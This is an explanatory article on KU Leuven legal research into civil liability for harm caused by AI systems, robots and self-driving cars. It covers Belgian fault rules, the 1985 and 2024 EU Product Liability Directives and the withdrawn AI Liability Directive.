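# KU Leuven research on civil liability for AI and autonomous systems

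## The researchers and the liability rules they work with

The Centre for IT and IP Law (CiTiP) is a research centre in the law faculty of KU Leuven, a Belgian university. Some of its researchers study civil liability for artificial intelligence, which determines who must pay when an AI system, a robot or a self-driving car injures a person or damages property. They deal mostly with extra-contractual liability, or tort, the duty to compensate someone for harm when the claim does not rest on a contract. For example, a pedestrian run over by a self-driving car has no contract with its manufacturer, so her claim against the manufacturer is extra-contractual.

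Jan De Bruyne, who heads the centre, leads this research. He began it at Ghent University, where he published on self-driving cars and product liability from 2017. At Leuven he and his co-authors turned to the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, and then to the fault rules in Belgium's new Civil Code, which took effect on 1 January 2025. The work has to combine European and Belgian law. The EU has harmonised liability for defective products, but De Bruyne and Ooms stress in *Tort Liability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that most other liability law is still national, and that national judges must interpret words such as "relevant" and "proportionate" even in the European texts.

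### From certifiers to robots

Liability is a fairly small part of CiTiP's work. The centre had more than 90 full-time researchers, according to a 2024 vacancy notice on the job site Academic Positions. *Research Unit KU Leuven Centre for IT & IP Law (CiTiP)*, on researchportal.be, lists the fields it is known for as privacy and information security, media law, intellectual property and e-health, and does not include liability.

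Before he turned to AI, De Bruyne studied the liability of third-party certifiers, firms that inspect a product, a ship or a borrower and vouch for it to people who never hired them. He defended his doctorate on the subject at Ghent in September 2018. His publications from those years cover credit rating agencies, the classification societies that certify ships and, with Cedric Vanleenhove, the Poly Implant Prothèse breast implant scandal. AI raises a closely related problem, in which someone suffers harm, several firms contributed to the product, and a court must decide how far up the chain the duty to compensate extends. According to the author notes in Smuha's *Contributors* (2025), his interest in AI dates from this doctoral research.

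Jan De Bruyne did his earliest studies of self-driving cars at Ghent, and the Ghent record in researchportal.be's *Jan De Bruyne* includes the articles he wrote with Jochen Tanghe and with Jarich Werbrouck. After his doctorate he spent two more years at Ghent as a postdoctoral researcher on robots and tort law. According to the Leuven record on the same page, he joined CiTiP in October 2019, so the two appointments overlapped for a year, and he has been responsible for the centre since 1 January 2024. Singapore Management University's profile, *Jan De Bruyne*, confirms that he is professor of IT law at KU Leuven and head of CiTiP.

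He rarely writes alone on AI liability. Orian Dheu and Charlotte Ducuing wrote the 2023 assessment of the Commission's two liability proposals with him, and Dheu also co-wrote a general article on AI and tort law that year. Elias Van Gool and Thomas Gils co-wrote the tort chapter of a book about AI and Belgian law with him. Van Gool had practised law at Baker McKenzie for four years before starting a joint doctorate at Leuven and Lille on liability for products and services, and Gils had practised intellectual property and data protection law before joining CiTiP. Wannes Ooms, a CiTiP researcher as of 2025, came from an in-house legal job in the semiconductor industry. Vanleenhove, who edited the book with De Bruyne, has never belonged to the Leuven centre. He took his doctorate at Ghent and in 2023 was a professor there and at the University of Liège.

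### Reading rules and inventing accidents

The group does doctrinal research. They work out what a rule means from its text, the preparatory documents (the explanatory papers that ministers and parliament produce while making a law), earlier judgments and other scholars' commentary. Among the judgments, they rely most on those of the Court of Cassation, Belgium's highest civil court. Then they apply the rule step by step to an imagined accident. If it gives no answer or two conflicting ones, they have found a gap or a contradiction.

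Software is a good example. De Bruyne and Ooms start from the Belgian statute that implemented the 1985 Product Liability Directive, the EU law that makes producers strictly liable for harm caused by defective products. The statute covered only tangible goods, and neither the Court of Cassation nor the European Court of Justice had ruled on whether a program sold without a device counted as one. A person harmed by such a program therefore could not know in advance whether the strict rules protected her. Findings of this sort are solid even without accident statistics, and lawmakers can act on them. The 2024 Product Liability Directive, which replaces the 1985 law, expressly covers software.

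The method is much weaker on empirical questions. It cannot show how often victims of AI accidents lose in court, how many never sue, or what a new liability rule would cost manufacturers and their insurers. When an insurer settles a claim, there is no judgment for scholars to read. The invented accidents also introduce bias, since researchers naturally pick cases that strain the rule and pass over the routine ones in which it works.

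Some of the researchers' claims need evidence that legal analysis cannot provide. De Bruyne and Ooms warn that victims of AI may have less chance of compensation than victims of ordinary products, and that people might then hesitate to use the technology. A close reading of the rules supports the first point as a possibility, but the second is a prediction about public behaviour, which would take surveys or market data to test. In the foreword to *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (2021), De Bruyne and Vanleenhove state that self-driving cars will make traffic safer because computers are generally much better drivers than humans. That could well be right, but legal analysis cannot check it. A European Commission expert group concluded in 2019 that existing national laws give victims of new technologies at least basic protection. Only court and insurance records could settle how far that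 protection reaches in practice.

### What a victim has to prove

One example from De Bruyne and Ooms is a robot vacuum cleaner that fails to recognise a human. Suppose it drives into a guest's ankle in her friend's hallway, and she falls, breaks her wrist and misses three weeks of work. She has no contract with the friend or the manufacturer, so she must bring an extra-contractual claim.

She can try a claim against the friend under fault-based liability, which arises only if the defendant was at fault. Belgium's rules on this are now in Book 6 of its new Civil Code, which covers extra-contractual liability. In Linklaters' *Civil Code* (2024), a law firm's English translation, Article 6.5 makes each person liable for damage they cause to another through fault, and Article 6.6 describes two kinds of fault. One is breaching a statutory rule that prescribes or forbids particular conduct. The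 other is falling short of the general standard of care, which is the conduct of a prudent and reasonable person in the same circumstances. To apply that standard, a judge can consider, among other things, which consequences were reasonably foreseeable and how the risk compared with the effort of avoiding it. Starting the vacuum cleaner in an unlit hallway just as visitors arrive might well be a fault. Scheduling it for an hour when nobody was due probably would not be, even if the guest came early.

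The guest can rely on strict liability against the manufacturer, so she does not have to prove fault. She still has to show that the product was defective, meaning that it failed to provide the safety people are entitled to expect. If it was, the manufacturer must pay, however careful it was. Belgium applies the same idea to the custodian of a defective thing, the person who has control over it, and the law presumes that this is the owner. So if the vacuum cleaner was defective, the friend could owe compensation without having been careless. Belgium must bring the 2024 Directive, which changes the rules on producers, into its own law by 9 December 2026. Hambückers (2026) reports in *Belgium moves to transpose new Product Liability Directive* that the government approved a preliminary draft bill on 18 July.

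On each of these routes, the guest must also prove damage and a causal link. Damage is the easier of the two to prove here, and includes her medical bills, lost wages and pain. For causation, a Belgian judge asks whether the fault or defect was a necessary condition of the harm. If the guest would have fallen without it, for example because she tripped over the carpet before the machine reached her, the claim fails.

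The burden of proof often decides the case. By default, each party must prove what it asserts, a rule that De Bruyne and Ooms trace in Belgian law to Article 8.4 of the Civil Code and Article 870 of the Judicial Code. The guest must therefore prove the fault or defect, the damage and the link between them. If the evidence leaves the judge in doubt about any of these, she loses, even if the defendant has said very little.

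### Where AI makes proof harder

When an ordinary vacuum cleaner fails, the evidence tends to be visible, such as a burnt wire inside the casing. A machine that steers itself with a trained model may show no damage. The model may have classified a foot as a chair leg, or detected the foot and misjudged the distance, and inspecting the machine from the outside won't show which. Lawyers call this opacity, and it affects the proof of both defect and causation. De Bruyne and Ooms take the point from Jean-Sébastien Borghetti, who argued that when a medical diagnostic tool gives a wrong diagnosis, there is "no obvious malfunctioning" from which a court could infer that the algorithm was defective. Doctors also get diagnoses wrong without being negligent, so a wrong diagnosis alone is weak evidence of a defect.

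The word "opacity" covers two different obstacles. In some cases the manufacturer has the information, such as sensor logs, test results and complaints from other customers, but the guest cannot get it. A court can solve this by ordering the company to hand the records over. In other cases nobody, including the developers, can explain why the model produced a given output, and documents will not help her much. She may also need an expert to interpret what she receives, and the expert's fee can exceed the compensation for a broken wrist.

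Fault and defect are harder to apply to systems that keep learning after they are sold. Suppose that the vacuum cleaner adapts to each home and has learned a faster route that runs close to the doorways. A developer sued for fault will say that this behaviour was not reasonably foreseeable. The claimant can reply that anyone who releases a machine that changes its own behaviour should foresee that some of the changes will be bad. In product liability, De Bruyne and Ooms ask whether an unpredictable deviation in a system's decisions counts as a defect at all. Even if it does, the producer may argue that nobody could have discovered it with the knowledge available at the time. These problems are narrower than the term "self-learning AI" suggests, because many products with AI inside do not learn in the customer's home. The manufacturer trains the model, freezes it and changes it by sending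 out updates. Each update is the manufacturer's own act, which a court can judge like any other.

Many people can also contribute to an AI system. De Bruyne and Ooms name software developers, hardware producers, data suppliers, owners, users and even public authorities. In the hallway accident, the contributors could also include the firm that supplied the camera and the friend who kept postponing an update. The guest has to choose whom to sue, and she may be certain that one of them caused her fall but unable to say which. Under Article 6.23 of Book 6, if similar acts by several people exposed her to the risk and she cannot establish which act caused the harm, each person is liable in proportion to the likelihood that his or her act caused it. Those who prove that their act did not cause the harm are not liable. She still has to show that each defendant did something for which the law holds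 that defendant liable, and a judge has to estimate the likelihoods. The number of contributors therefore complicates fault claims most. If she sues the producer of the finished vacuum cleaner for a defect, she can treat the software as a component and need not work out which supplier made the mistake.

Lawmakers can ease the claimant's position in several ways without dropping the requirements for liability. A court can order disclosure, or it can apply a rebuttable presumption, which means treating something as proved unless the defendant shows otherwise. A statute can go further and reverse the burden of proof, so that the defendant must show from the outset that it was careful. Much of the later European debate was about which of these devices to use, which is partly a question of who should lose when nobody can find out what happened.

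### *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*

De Bruyne and Vanleenhove edited *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (Intersentia, February 2021), which covers many fields besides liability. In its 18 chapters, scholars from Leuven, Ghent, Antwerp and elsewhere examine field by field how AI may affect Belgian law. The fields include contracts, consumer credit, insurance, data protection, intellectual property, tax, employment, social security, health care, arbitration and autonomous weapons. The opening chapter explains machine learning to lawyers.

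De Bruyne and Vanleenhove say they chose topics that already had attention in international scholarship and policy, and that the choice also depended on which researchers were working on AI between April and October 2019. The book is therefore a survey of what Belgian legal scholars were doing at the time. AI may also raise problems in fields without their own chapter, such as criminal law.

The second edition of *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* (De Bruyne and Vanleenhove, 2023) appeared in January 2023 with 20 chapters and 668 pages. It has new chapters on media law and competition law, and several authors updated their texts.

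In Chapter 14, on tort, De Bruyne, Van Gool and Gils ask whether Belgium's traditional liability rules suit systems that act autonomously and whose workings are hard to see. They cover fault, product liability, the custodian's liability for defective things, damage and causation. They also discuss legal personality, the idea that the law could give an AI system rights and duties, so that a victim might sue it directly. Alexander Appelmans, Maarten Herbosch and Benjamin Verheye consider the same idea for contracts in the preceding chapter. They draw on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave manage, to look for a way to spread the risk of a faulty contract more evenly between the parties.

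Both editions came out before Book 6 took effect, so De Bruyne, Van Gool and Gils assessed fault under the old Civil Code, whose few articles on the subject dated from 1804, and product liability under the rules of the 1985 Directive. De Bruyne had already applied the Directive's rules to self-driving cars while in Ghent.

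## Self-driving cars and product liability, from 2017 to the new directive

In *Liability for Damage Caused by Autonomous Vehicles*, De Bruyne and Tanghe (2017) examined how Belgian tort law would apply to the users and producers of self-driving cars. They expected software to make traffic much safer but not to end accidents, because self-driving cars would share the road with human drivers for a long time. They also cited predictions that driverless cars could be available within five to twenty years. By 2022, companies were selling driverless taxi rides in parts of a few American and Chinese cities.

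### From the driver to the producer

In *The Rise of Self-Driving Cars*, De Bruyne and Vanleenhove (2018) split driving into five steps: locating the car, perceiving its surroundings, interpreting them, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Parking sensors and navigation help a human driver with the early steps. On their account, a car becomes self-driving when its software makes the decision.

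A driver's fault usually lies in a bad decision or a lapse of attention, but if the software runs a red light, the person in the back seat has made no decision. The Belgian Highway Code at the time required every vehicle to have a driver who could perform the necessary actions and had the vehicle under control. A sleeping passenger meets neither condition. Victims would struggle to show who the driver was, let alone that the driver was at fault. They would therefore turn to the manufacturers of the car or its software, which De Bruyne and Werbrouck (2018), in *Merging self-driving cars with the Law*, called "deep-pocket" defendants.

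In practice, the injured person may notice the shift less. EU law lets her claim directly from the car's liability insurer, and De Bruyne and Vanleenhove note that victims usually do so. Belgian law can also make the custodian of a defective car liable without fault, as with the vacuum cleaner, so the owner's insurer might have to pay even though nobody drove badly. The insurer would then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. In such cases product liability determines which company pays, and the victim may never have to prove a defect herself.

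### Software and "legitimate expectations" under the 1985 Directive

The 1985 Product Liability Directive still governs every car placed on the market before 9 December 2026. The producer can escape liability by proving, for example, that the defect probably did not exist when it put the car into circulation, or that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of that time. The victim has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. Her right to claim expires in any case ten years after the producer put the car into circulation.

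Article 2 of the Directive defines a product as "all movables" and does not require them to be tangible, a requirement the Belgian statute added. De Bruyne and Tanghe concluded that software falls within the Directive, and Belgian commentators have largely accepted that reading. A year later, De Bruyne and Vanleenhove still called the point uncertain. The question makes little difference in most car accidents, since the victim can sue the manufacturer of the finished car, which is clearly a product. It matters when the victim wants to sue the company that wrote the driving software, perhaps because the carmaker is insolvent.

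De Bruyne and Tanghe were more concerned about the definition of a defect. They warned that for self-driving cars the benchmark of legitimate expectations comes close to absolute safety. Supporters of the technology point out that software does not get tired, drink or check social media. If the public is therefore entitled to expect a car that never makes a driver's mistakes, almost any crash that the software causes will look like proof of a defect.

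A court need not go that far, because the test is what people are *entitled* to expect, which can be less than advertising has led them to hope for. But the court would then need a benchmark, which the 1985 Directive does not provide. De Bruyne and Vanleenhove describe a fatal crash in which a Tesla's autopilot sensors could not distinguish a white trailer crossing the highway from the bright sky behind it. A system with that weakness might still cause fewer deaths per kilometre than human drivers do. A judge could therefore find it safe by comparing accident rates, or defective by considering what an attentive person would have seen at that moment.

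The choice also affects how soon manufacturers sell the cars. De Bruyne and Werbrouck cite Maurice Schellekens, who wrote that a "chilling effect of liability law" could delay automated cars. If the cars are safer, a delay also means more deaths. De Bruyne and Werbrouck give no figures for how strongly liability influences carmakers.

### Eighteen-year-old brakes

De Bruyne and Werbrouck thought the debate had concentrated too much on software and defect, so they took up the ten-year limit instead. In their example, someone buys a self-driving car in 2018, and an update in 2027 makes its software new again. In 2036, a defect in the original brakes causes damage.

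The outcome depends on whether the update turned the car into a new product. The 1985 Directive has no rule on this, so De Bruyne and Werbrouck borrowed one from the European Commission's 2016 "Blue Guide" to product rules. Under the guide, important changes to a product's original performance, purpose or type may make it a new product. Software updates resemble maintenance if they do not affect the product's compliance with the applicable requirements. De Bruyne and Werbrouck concluded that, for a car, the answer depends on how far the update changed its behaviour in traffic.

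If the update made a new car, a new ten-year period started in 2027 and covers the whole vehicle until 2037. The producer is then liable for brakes it first put into circulation eighteen years before the accident. If the update was only maintenance, the original period ended in 2028 and the victim has no claim under the Directive. De Bruyne and Werbrouck put the average age of cars at roughly twelve to fifteen years, so many would still be on the road after the ten-year limit.

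They called the time limits "inherently incompatible" with autonomous vehicles, which is too strong. Ordinary cars also outlive the ten-year limit, and the victim in 2036 may still have a claim based on fault or against the car's custodian. Even if the period restarts, she has to show that the brakes were defective and not just worn out. The example shows only that a software update could restart the period for mechanical parts it never touched, and the 1985 text gives courts almost no guidance on when an update does so.

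### Accidents across borders

De Bruyne and Vanleenhove also examined which country's courts would hear a case about a cross-border accident and which country's law would apply. In one of their examples, a self-driving car with a faulty camera hits a Croatian driver in Berlin. The car belongs to a Frenchman, and a Swedish company built it in Ghent. The Croatian can sue the manufacturer in Sweden, where it is based; in Germany, where the damage occurred; or in Belgium, where it built the car.

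Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, the law of the country where the damage occurred generally governs a claim against the French owner, so a court would apply German law. Product liability claims follow a separate sequence of rules. Because the victim and the manufacturer live in different countries, Croatian law applies if the manufacturer sells that type of car in Croatia. De Bruyne and Vanleenhove found that these rules cope well with self-driving cars, but they identified an older problem. Some member states belong to Hague conventions from the 1970s with different rules, so courts in different countries can still apply different national laws to the same accident.

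### What the 2024 Directive changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December, which would have left products sold on that day under neither the old nor the new directive. Member states may not give victims more or less protection than the directive provides, except where it allows them to.

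Software is now expressly a product. Under the preamble to *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which guides interpretation, this applies whether the software is on a device or in the cloud, and courts should treat AI developers as manufacturers. De Bruyne and Tanghe's reading from 2017 has become law. The new rules exclude free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a carmaker builds a volunteer's free object-recognition program into its cars, someone injured by a defect in the program can sue the carmaker but not the volunteer. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does taking personal data in return, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

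The 2024 Directive keeps the expectation test, and with it the problem of near-absolute safety. It adds that a product is also defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires. It keeps the 1985 rule that the arrival of a better product does not by itself make an older one defective, and now mentions updates and upgrades there too. That rule protects a carmaker whose competitor releases a better system, but it does not settle whether a judge should compare the car with an average human driver, a careful one or another machine. Under the preamble, a court could treat a product as defective when another from the same production series has already been proved defective. One judgment could therefore affect thousands of cars in a fleet with identical software.

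Courts must now consider a car's ability to keep learning after its sale when they assess whether it is defective. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. This largely answers De Bruyne and Ooms, who asked whether an unpredictable deviation counts as a defect. However, the binding article lists learning only as one factor, so a claimant still has to persuade the judge that the car was less safe than people could expect.

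### Control through updates

Under the 1985 rules, liability depended almost entirely on the moment when the producer put the product into circulation. The 2024 Directive gives the manufacturer continuing responsibilities while the product is within its "control". A manufacturer has control if it can supply software updates itself or through another company. It also controls components and modifications that it authorises. Most makers of connected cars will therefore keep control for years after the sale.

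Suppose a carmaker learns in 2030 that its 2027 model misjudges the speed of electric scooters, and does not send out a correction. Under Article 11 it can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software within its control, or from its failure to supply an update that the car needed to stay safe. A court assessing the defect can also consider when the car left the carmaker's control, which may be long after 2027.

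The state-of-the-art defence has changed in a similar way. A manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Article 11 now refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or during the period" of the manufacturer's control. The word "or" is somewhat open to interpretation, but letting the manufacturer choose the earlier moment would make the reference to control pointless. Near-miss reports from a fleet should also make the defence harder to use each year, because enough reports make even a rare error discoverable. Member states can keep existing rules that exclude the defence and introduce new exclusions for specific categories of products if a public interest justifies them.

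### Proof and compensation

If a self-driving car hits a cyclist, Article 10 of the 2024 Directive leaves her with the same initial burden of proof as before. But if she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. This could include sensor logs and test results. The court must consider trade secrets and can take measures to keep them confidential. It can also require the evidence to be presented clearly, which matters when it consists of several gigabytes of sensor data. Manufacturers can also request disclosure from claimants.

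The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose required evidence, if the car breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary circumstances. Swerving off an empty, dry road into a wall is an obvious malfunction, but braking half a second late for a cyclist in poor light may not be. Borghetti makes the same point about medical diagnosis. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.

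Article 10 contains a further presumption of defect, causation or both. It applies if, despite disclosure, the cyclist faces "excessive difficulties" in proving her case, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and she shows that a defect or a causal link is likely. This fits cases where even the developers cannot explain an output. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

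If the cyclist wins, she can recover for her injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for her bicycle. The new rules also cover the destruction or corruption of data that she does not use for professional purposes. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. The rules exclude damage to the defective product itself and damage that a defective component does to the product it is built into, so if faulty driving software wrecks the car, its owner must rely on the sales contract or insurance to recover its value. An insurer that has paid the cyclist can take over her claim against the manufacturer where national law or a contract allows it.

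### The brakes again

In a version of this example under the 2024 Directive, a manufacturer places a car on the market in 2027 and updates its software in 2036. The original brakes cause an accident in 2045. The Directive keeps the ten-year period, so a claim based on the original car expires in 2037. The extended 25-year period does not help this victim, because it covers only personal injuries that take a long time to appear.

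Under the new text, the period restarts after a "substantial modification", and Article 4 leaves the threshold to product safety rules. Where these set none, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also change the nature of the hazard, create a new hazard or increase the risk. An upgrade that allowed a motorway system to drive through towns might qualify, but an ordinary security patch would not. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) reports that a product counts as newly made available when a software update or an AI system's own learning substantially modifies it.

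If the 2036 update was substantial, the victim has until 2046 to sue, and the manufacturer may have to pay for eighteen-year-old brakes, as in the original example. It can still avoid liability by proving that the brakes were probably sound in 2027 and deteriorated later. Article 11 also exempts someone who modifies the car outside the manufacturer's control from liability for parts the modification did not affect. A firm that installs its own driving software and resells the car can use this exemption, but a manufacturer that updates its own car cannot.

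If the update was not substantial, the victim of 2045 is eight years too late. Both outcomes that troubled De Bruyne and Werbrouck are therefore still possible, although courts now have a definition to help them choose. The definition also gives manufacturers some influence where the fallback test applies, because future upgrades they describe in the initial risk assessment are less likely to count as substantial, and so less likely to restart the ten years.

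The gap is harder to defend if the update itself weakens the brakes. In 2045 the manufacturer may still control the car, and it cannot argue that the software defect arose after the sale. But Article 17 does not extend the ten-year period to match how long the manufacturer keeps control. The victim could argue that the update is a separate product, with its own ten-year period starting in 2036. The articles do not make clear whether this argument works for an update to an existing car.

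### Too much, too little or enough

The adopted text still contains the open-ended words that De Bruyne and Ooms pointed out, such as "proportionate". Its terms "plausibility" and "excessive difficulties" are no clearer, so two judges could agree on all the technical facts of a crash and still disagree on whether the claimant is entitled to a presumption.

Lawyers who defend companies have been more alarmed. Lanphear, Speier and Vandenberghe (2026) call the presumptions claimant-friendly and are particularly concerned that the Finnish and Swedish proposals drop the word "excessive". They expect claimants to file wherever the presumption is easiest to obtain. That risk looks smaller in light of De Bruyne and Vanleenhove's work, because a Finnish court does not automatically apply Finnish product liability law. It may apply Croatian law to a Croatian victim's claim. However, courts generally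 follow their own procedural rules on disclosure, so differences in those rules could well influence where people sue.

The reform can look too weak to victims, who still bear the initial burden of proof, may need an expert to show that a defect is likely, and lose their claims after ten years even if the manufacturer is still updating the car. Others doubted that cars needed new rules so soon. De Bruyne and Werbrouck report that GEAR 2030, a high-level group advising the EU on the car industry, considered the motor insurance and product liability directives then in force sufficient at least for systems expected by 2020. That judgment did not extend to the driverless cars that came later. For these, the new disclosure duty is probably the most useful change, because the manufacturer holds most of the evidence about what the car detected and decided.

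### Belgium's unfinished law

Belgium's current product liability rules are in Articles 6.41 to 6.55 of the Civil Code (Altius, *The new Product Liability Directive*, 2026). The preliminary draft bill of July 2026 would amend them and add an Article 877/1 to the Judicial Code. The government describes this as a partial transposition (SPF Chancellerie du Premier Ministre, *Transposition de la directive européenne relative à la responsabilité*, 2026). The new article appears to concern the disclosure of evidence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the Belgian government accepts that the disclosure duty goes beyond the document production that Article 877 already allows.

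The government sent the draft to the Council of State for an opinion. Hambückers explained in August that the government would then have to file a bill in the Chamber of Representatives, which could amend it before adopting it. At the time, Hambückers saw no indication that Belgium would miss the deadline of 9 December. In September, Lanphear and colleagues listed Belgium among twelve member states with draft legislation, while Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. As of early December 2026, the government's draft is the only confirmed step, and it is uncertain whether Belgium will have a law in time.

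A delay would matter to victims because a directive binds the state but does not by itself impose duties on a private company. Someone injured by a car sold in mid-December could not rely directly on the new presumptions against its manufacturer. A Belgian judge would have to interpret the existing articles, which still define a product as a tangible good, in line with the Directive as far as their wording allows.

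## The proposed AI Liability Directive, from 2022 to its withdrawal in 2025

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed on 28 September 2022 together with the new product liability rules, never became law. It would have made fault-based claims for harm caused by AI easier to prove. Product liability compensates a cyclist for her injuries, but it does not cover every loss that an AI system can cause. If software discriminates against a job applicant, she has no injury or property damage, so she needs a fault-based claim, and the rules for those differ from one member state to the next.

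### From strict liability to rules on proof

The European Parliament had wanted to go further. In 2017 it asked the Commission to consider a law on liability for robots and raised the idea of electronic personhood, which *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* calls "much-criticised". In its 2019 report, the Commission's expert group recommended reversing the burden of proof in some cases, for example when a defendant had broken a safety rule meant to prevent the damage. In October 2020 Parliament adopted a second resolution, by the German MEP Axel Voss, with a complete draft regulation. It would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, and other operators liable unless they proved they were not at fault. The Commission then proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and dealt with compensation separately a year and a half later.

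The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) was much more cautious than Parliament's draft. The Commission did not want to reverse the burden of proof, because it feared that greater liability risks would hamper innovation. In its public consultation, most businesses had called strict liability disproportionate, while citizens, consumer organisations and academic institutions strongly supported it. The Commission postponed strict liability and compulsory insurance until a review five years after the deadline for implementing the directive in national law. Until then, victims would get court-ordered disclosure of evidence and rebuttable presumptions. Companies could use these too, for any type of damage that national law compensates.

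### A claim over hiring software

Suppose a woman applies for a job at a supermarket chain. The chain's software scores each application and automatically rejects those below a threshold, including hers. She learns that several men with similar CVs got interviews, and suspects that the developer trained the software on records of mostly male employees. The AI Act treats this kind of recruitment software as high-risk. The developer is the provider and the chain is the deployer, called the "user" in the 2022 text.

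Cristina Frattone explains in *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the 2024 Product Liability Directive does not cover purely financial loss or infringements of personality rights. A person who suffers only these harms therefore cannot use product liability.

Under Article 3 of the proposal, the applicant would first ask the chain or the developer for evidence about the software. If they refused, she could ask a court to order disclosure even before suing, to help her find out whether she had a case. The tests of plausibility and proportionality were the same as in the 2024 Directive. The men's interviews might be enough to make her claim plausible, and the court might then order disclosure of the records of how the developer checked its training data. If she had sued only the chain and wanted documents from the developer, she would first have to make all proportionate attempts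 to get them from the chain. These rules would have applied only to high-risk systems, because the AI Act requires companies to keep detailed records for those.

If she sued the developer and it ignored the court's order, the court would presume the breach that the evidence was meant to prove, in this case a breach of the duty of care to use suitable training data. The developer could rebut the presumption. Neither its earlier refusal to answer her letter nor a refusal by a company she had not sued would trigger the presumption.

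She would still have to connect the bad training data to her low score, and perhaps nobody can explain how the model produced it. Article 4 allowed the court to presume this link under three conditions:

- The applicant proved the defendant's fault, or the court presumed it because the defendant withheld evidence. The fault had to be the breach of a duty of care directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred.
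- It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced what the software produced.
- The applicant proved that the software's output, or its failure to produce one, gave rise to her damage.

Only breaches of certain AI Act requirements counted as fault by the provider of a high-risk system, namely those on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and corrective action. The AI Act requires providers to examine their data for possible bias, so her claim could rest on the developer's failure to do so. A failure to register the software with an authority would not have helped her, because it could hardly have influenced her score. Against the chain, she could rely on a breach of the instructions for use, the use of irrelevant input data, or a breach of duties of care in other laws.

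The presumption was less useful in hiring than in a road accident because it linked the fault to the score but not the score to the applicant's loss. If forty people applied for one job, she would probably not have got it even without the fault. National law would determine whether she could claim for a lost chance or for the discrimination itself.

The presumption did not apply to a high-risk system if the defendant showed that the applicant could reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself. The Commission hoped that this exception would encourage companies to be open. For other AI systems, the presumption applied only if the court found that proving the link was excessively difficult. Private users faced it only if they had materially interfered with how the system operated, or had failed to set operating conditions that they were required and able to set.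 It therefore did not apply to the friend who simply switched on a vacuum cleaner. Any defendant could rebut the presumption. The developer might show, for instance, that a model trained on balanced data also rejected the applicant because she lacked a licence that the job required.

The proposal would have protected her much less if a recruiter had looked at the score and then rejected her. Under recital 15, the directive did not cover damage caused by a human assessment when the AI system had only provided information or advice. The European Commission reasoned that causation in such cases was no harder to prove than without AI. That is doubtful if the recruiter has five hundred applications and follows the ranking. Frattone thought this exclusion weakened the directive significantly, but that courts could have narrowed it by drawing on *Schufa*. In that judgment, the EU Court of Justice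 dealt with credit scores that strongly shape another company's decision. Until a court narrowed the exclusion, the chain could have tried to avoid the directive by having an employee click "reject".

Even for automatic rejections, the directive would have added less to the claim against the chain than it first seems, because EU equality law already requires employers to disprove discrimination once an applicant establishes facts from which a court can presume it. The applicant would have gained more from the directive's rules on access to documents, and from using the directive in a claim against the developer, which would not have been her employer.

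### Fault and duty of care

De Bruyne, Dheu and Ducuing (2023), in *The European Commission's approach to extra-contractual liability and AI*, welcomed both of the Commission's proposals but found unclear terms, an uncertain fit with other EU initiatives and many problems of interpretation in the fault rules. They objected more fundamentally to the product liability proposal, which they thought tried to capture all liability issues with AI and so lost its connection to the idea of a product. In 2025, De Bruyne and Ooms repeated the criticism of the fault rules, using Belgian law to show where the text could cause problems.

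Article 4 treated fault as the breach of a duty of care, but in Belgium a person can be at fault without breaching a pre-existing duty. De Bruyne and Ooms quote the legal scholar Marc Kruithof, who regards the general level of care as a "yardstick" for judging conduct and not as a legal duty. A Belgian judge could find the supermarket chain at fault simply because a prudent employer would have tried the software on old applications first. The chain might then argue that the presumption of causation cannot apply because no law imposes a duty to test hiring software.

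That argument would probably have failed, since the preamble describes duties of care as expressions of how a reasonable person should act. But the duty also had to be "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred". A general standard of prudence is not aimed at any particular damage, so judges could well have disagreed about whether it met this test.

De Bruyne and Ooms also asked whether fault in the directive required personal blame. Belgian law required it at the time. The wrongful act had to come from the person's free will, and the person had to be able to control their conduct and assess its consequences. Book 6 has since changed the definition of fault. The directive did not settle whether its own notion of fault included personal blame or whether national law could add it. The question would rarely matter in a claim against a software company, but it could matter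 in a claim against a private user with severe dementia.

Foreseeability would come up more often. Under Belgian law, people breach the standard of care only if they could reasonably foresee that their conduct might cause some kind of damage. If the developer checked for bias against women, but the software learned to mark down people from certain neighbourhoods, the developer would say that nobody could have foreseen this. De Bruyne and Ooms found it unclear whether the directive's duty of care included foreseeability or left it to national courts.

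They expected national judges to interpret these concepts, and open terms such as "proportionate", in line with their own legal traditions. One court might consider three interviewed men enough for a plausible claim, while another might demand statistics. Frattone cites judgments on automated decisions with quite different outcomes. In 2014 Germany's Federal Supreme Court protected a credit-scoring formula as a trade secret, while in 2020 the District Court of The Hague found that an automated system for targeting social fraud investigations violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The two courts were answering different legal questions, so their judgments are weak evidence of how they would have applied the same disclosure rule. The EU Court of Justice could also have clarified the directive's own terms over time, but not the parts of fault that the directive left to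 national law.

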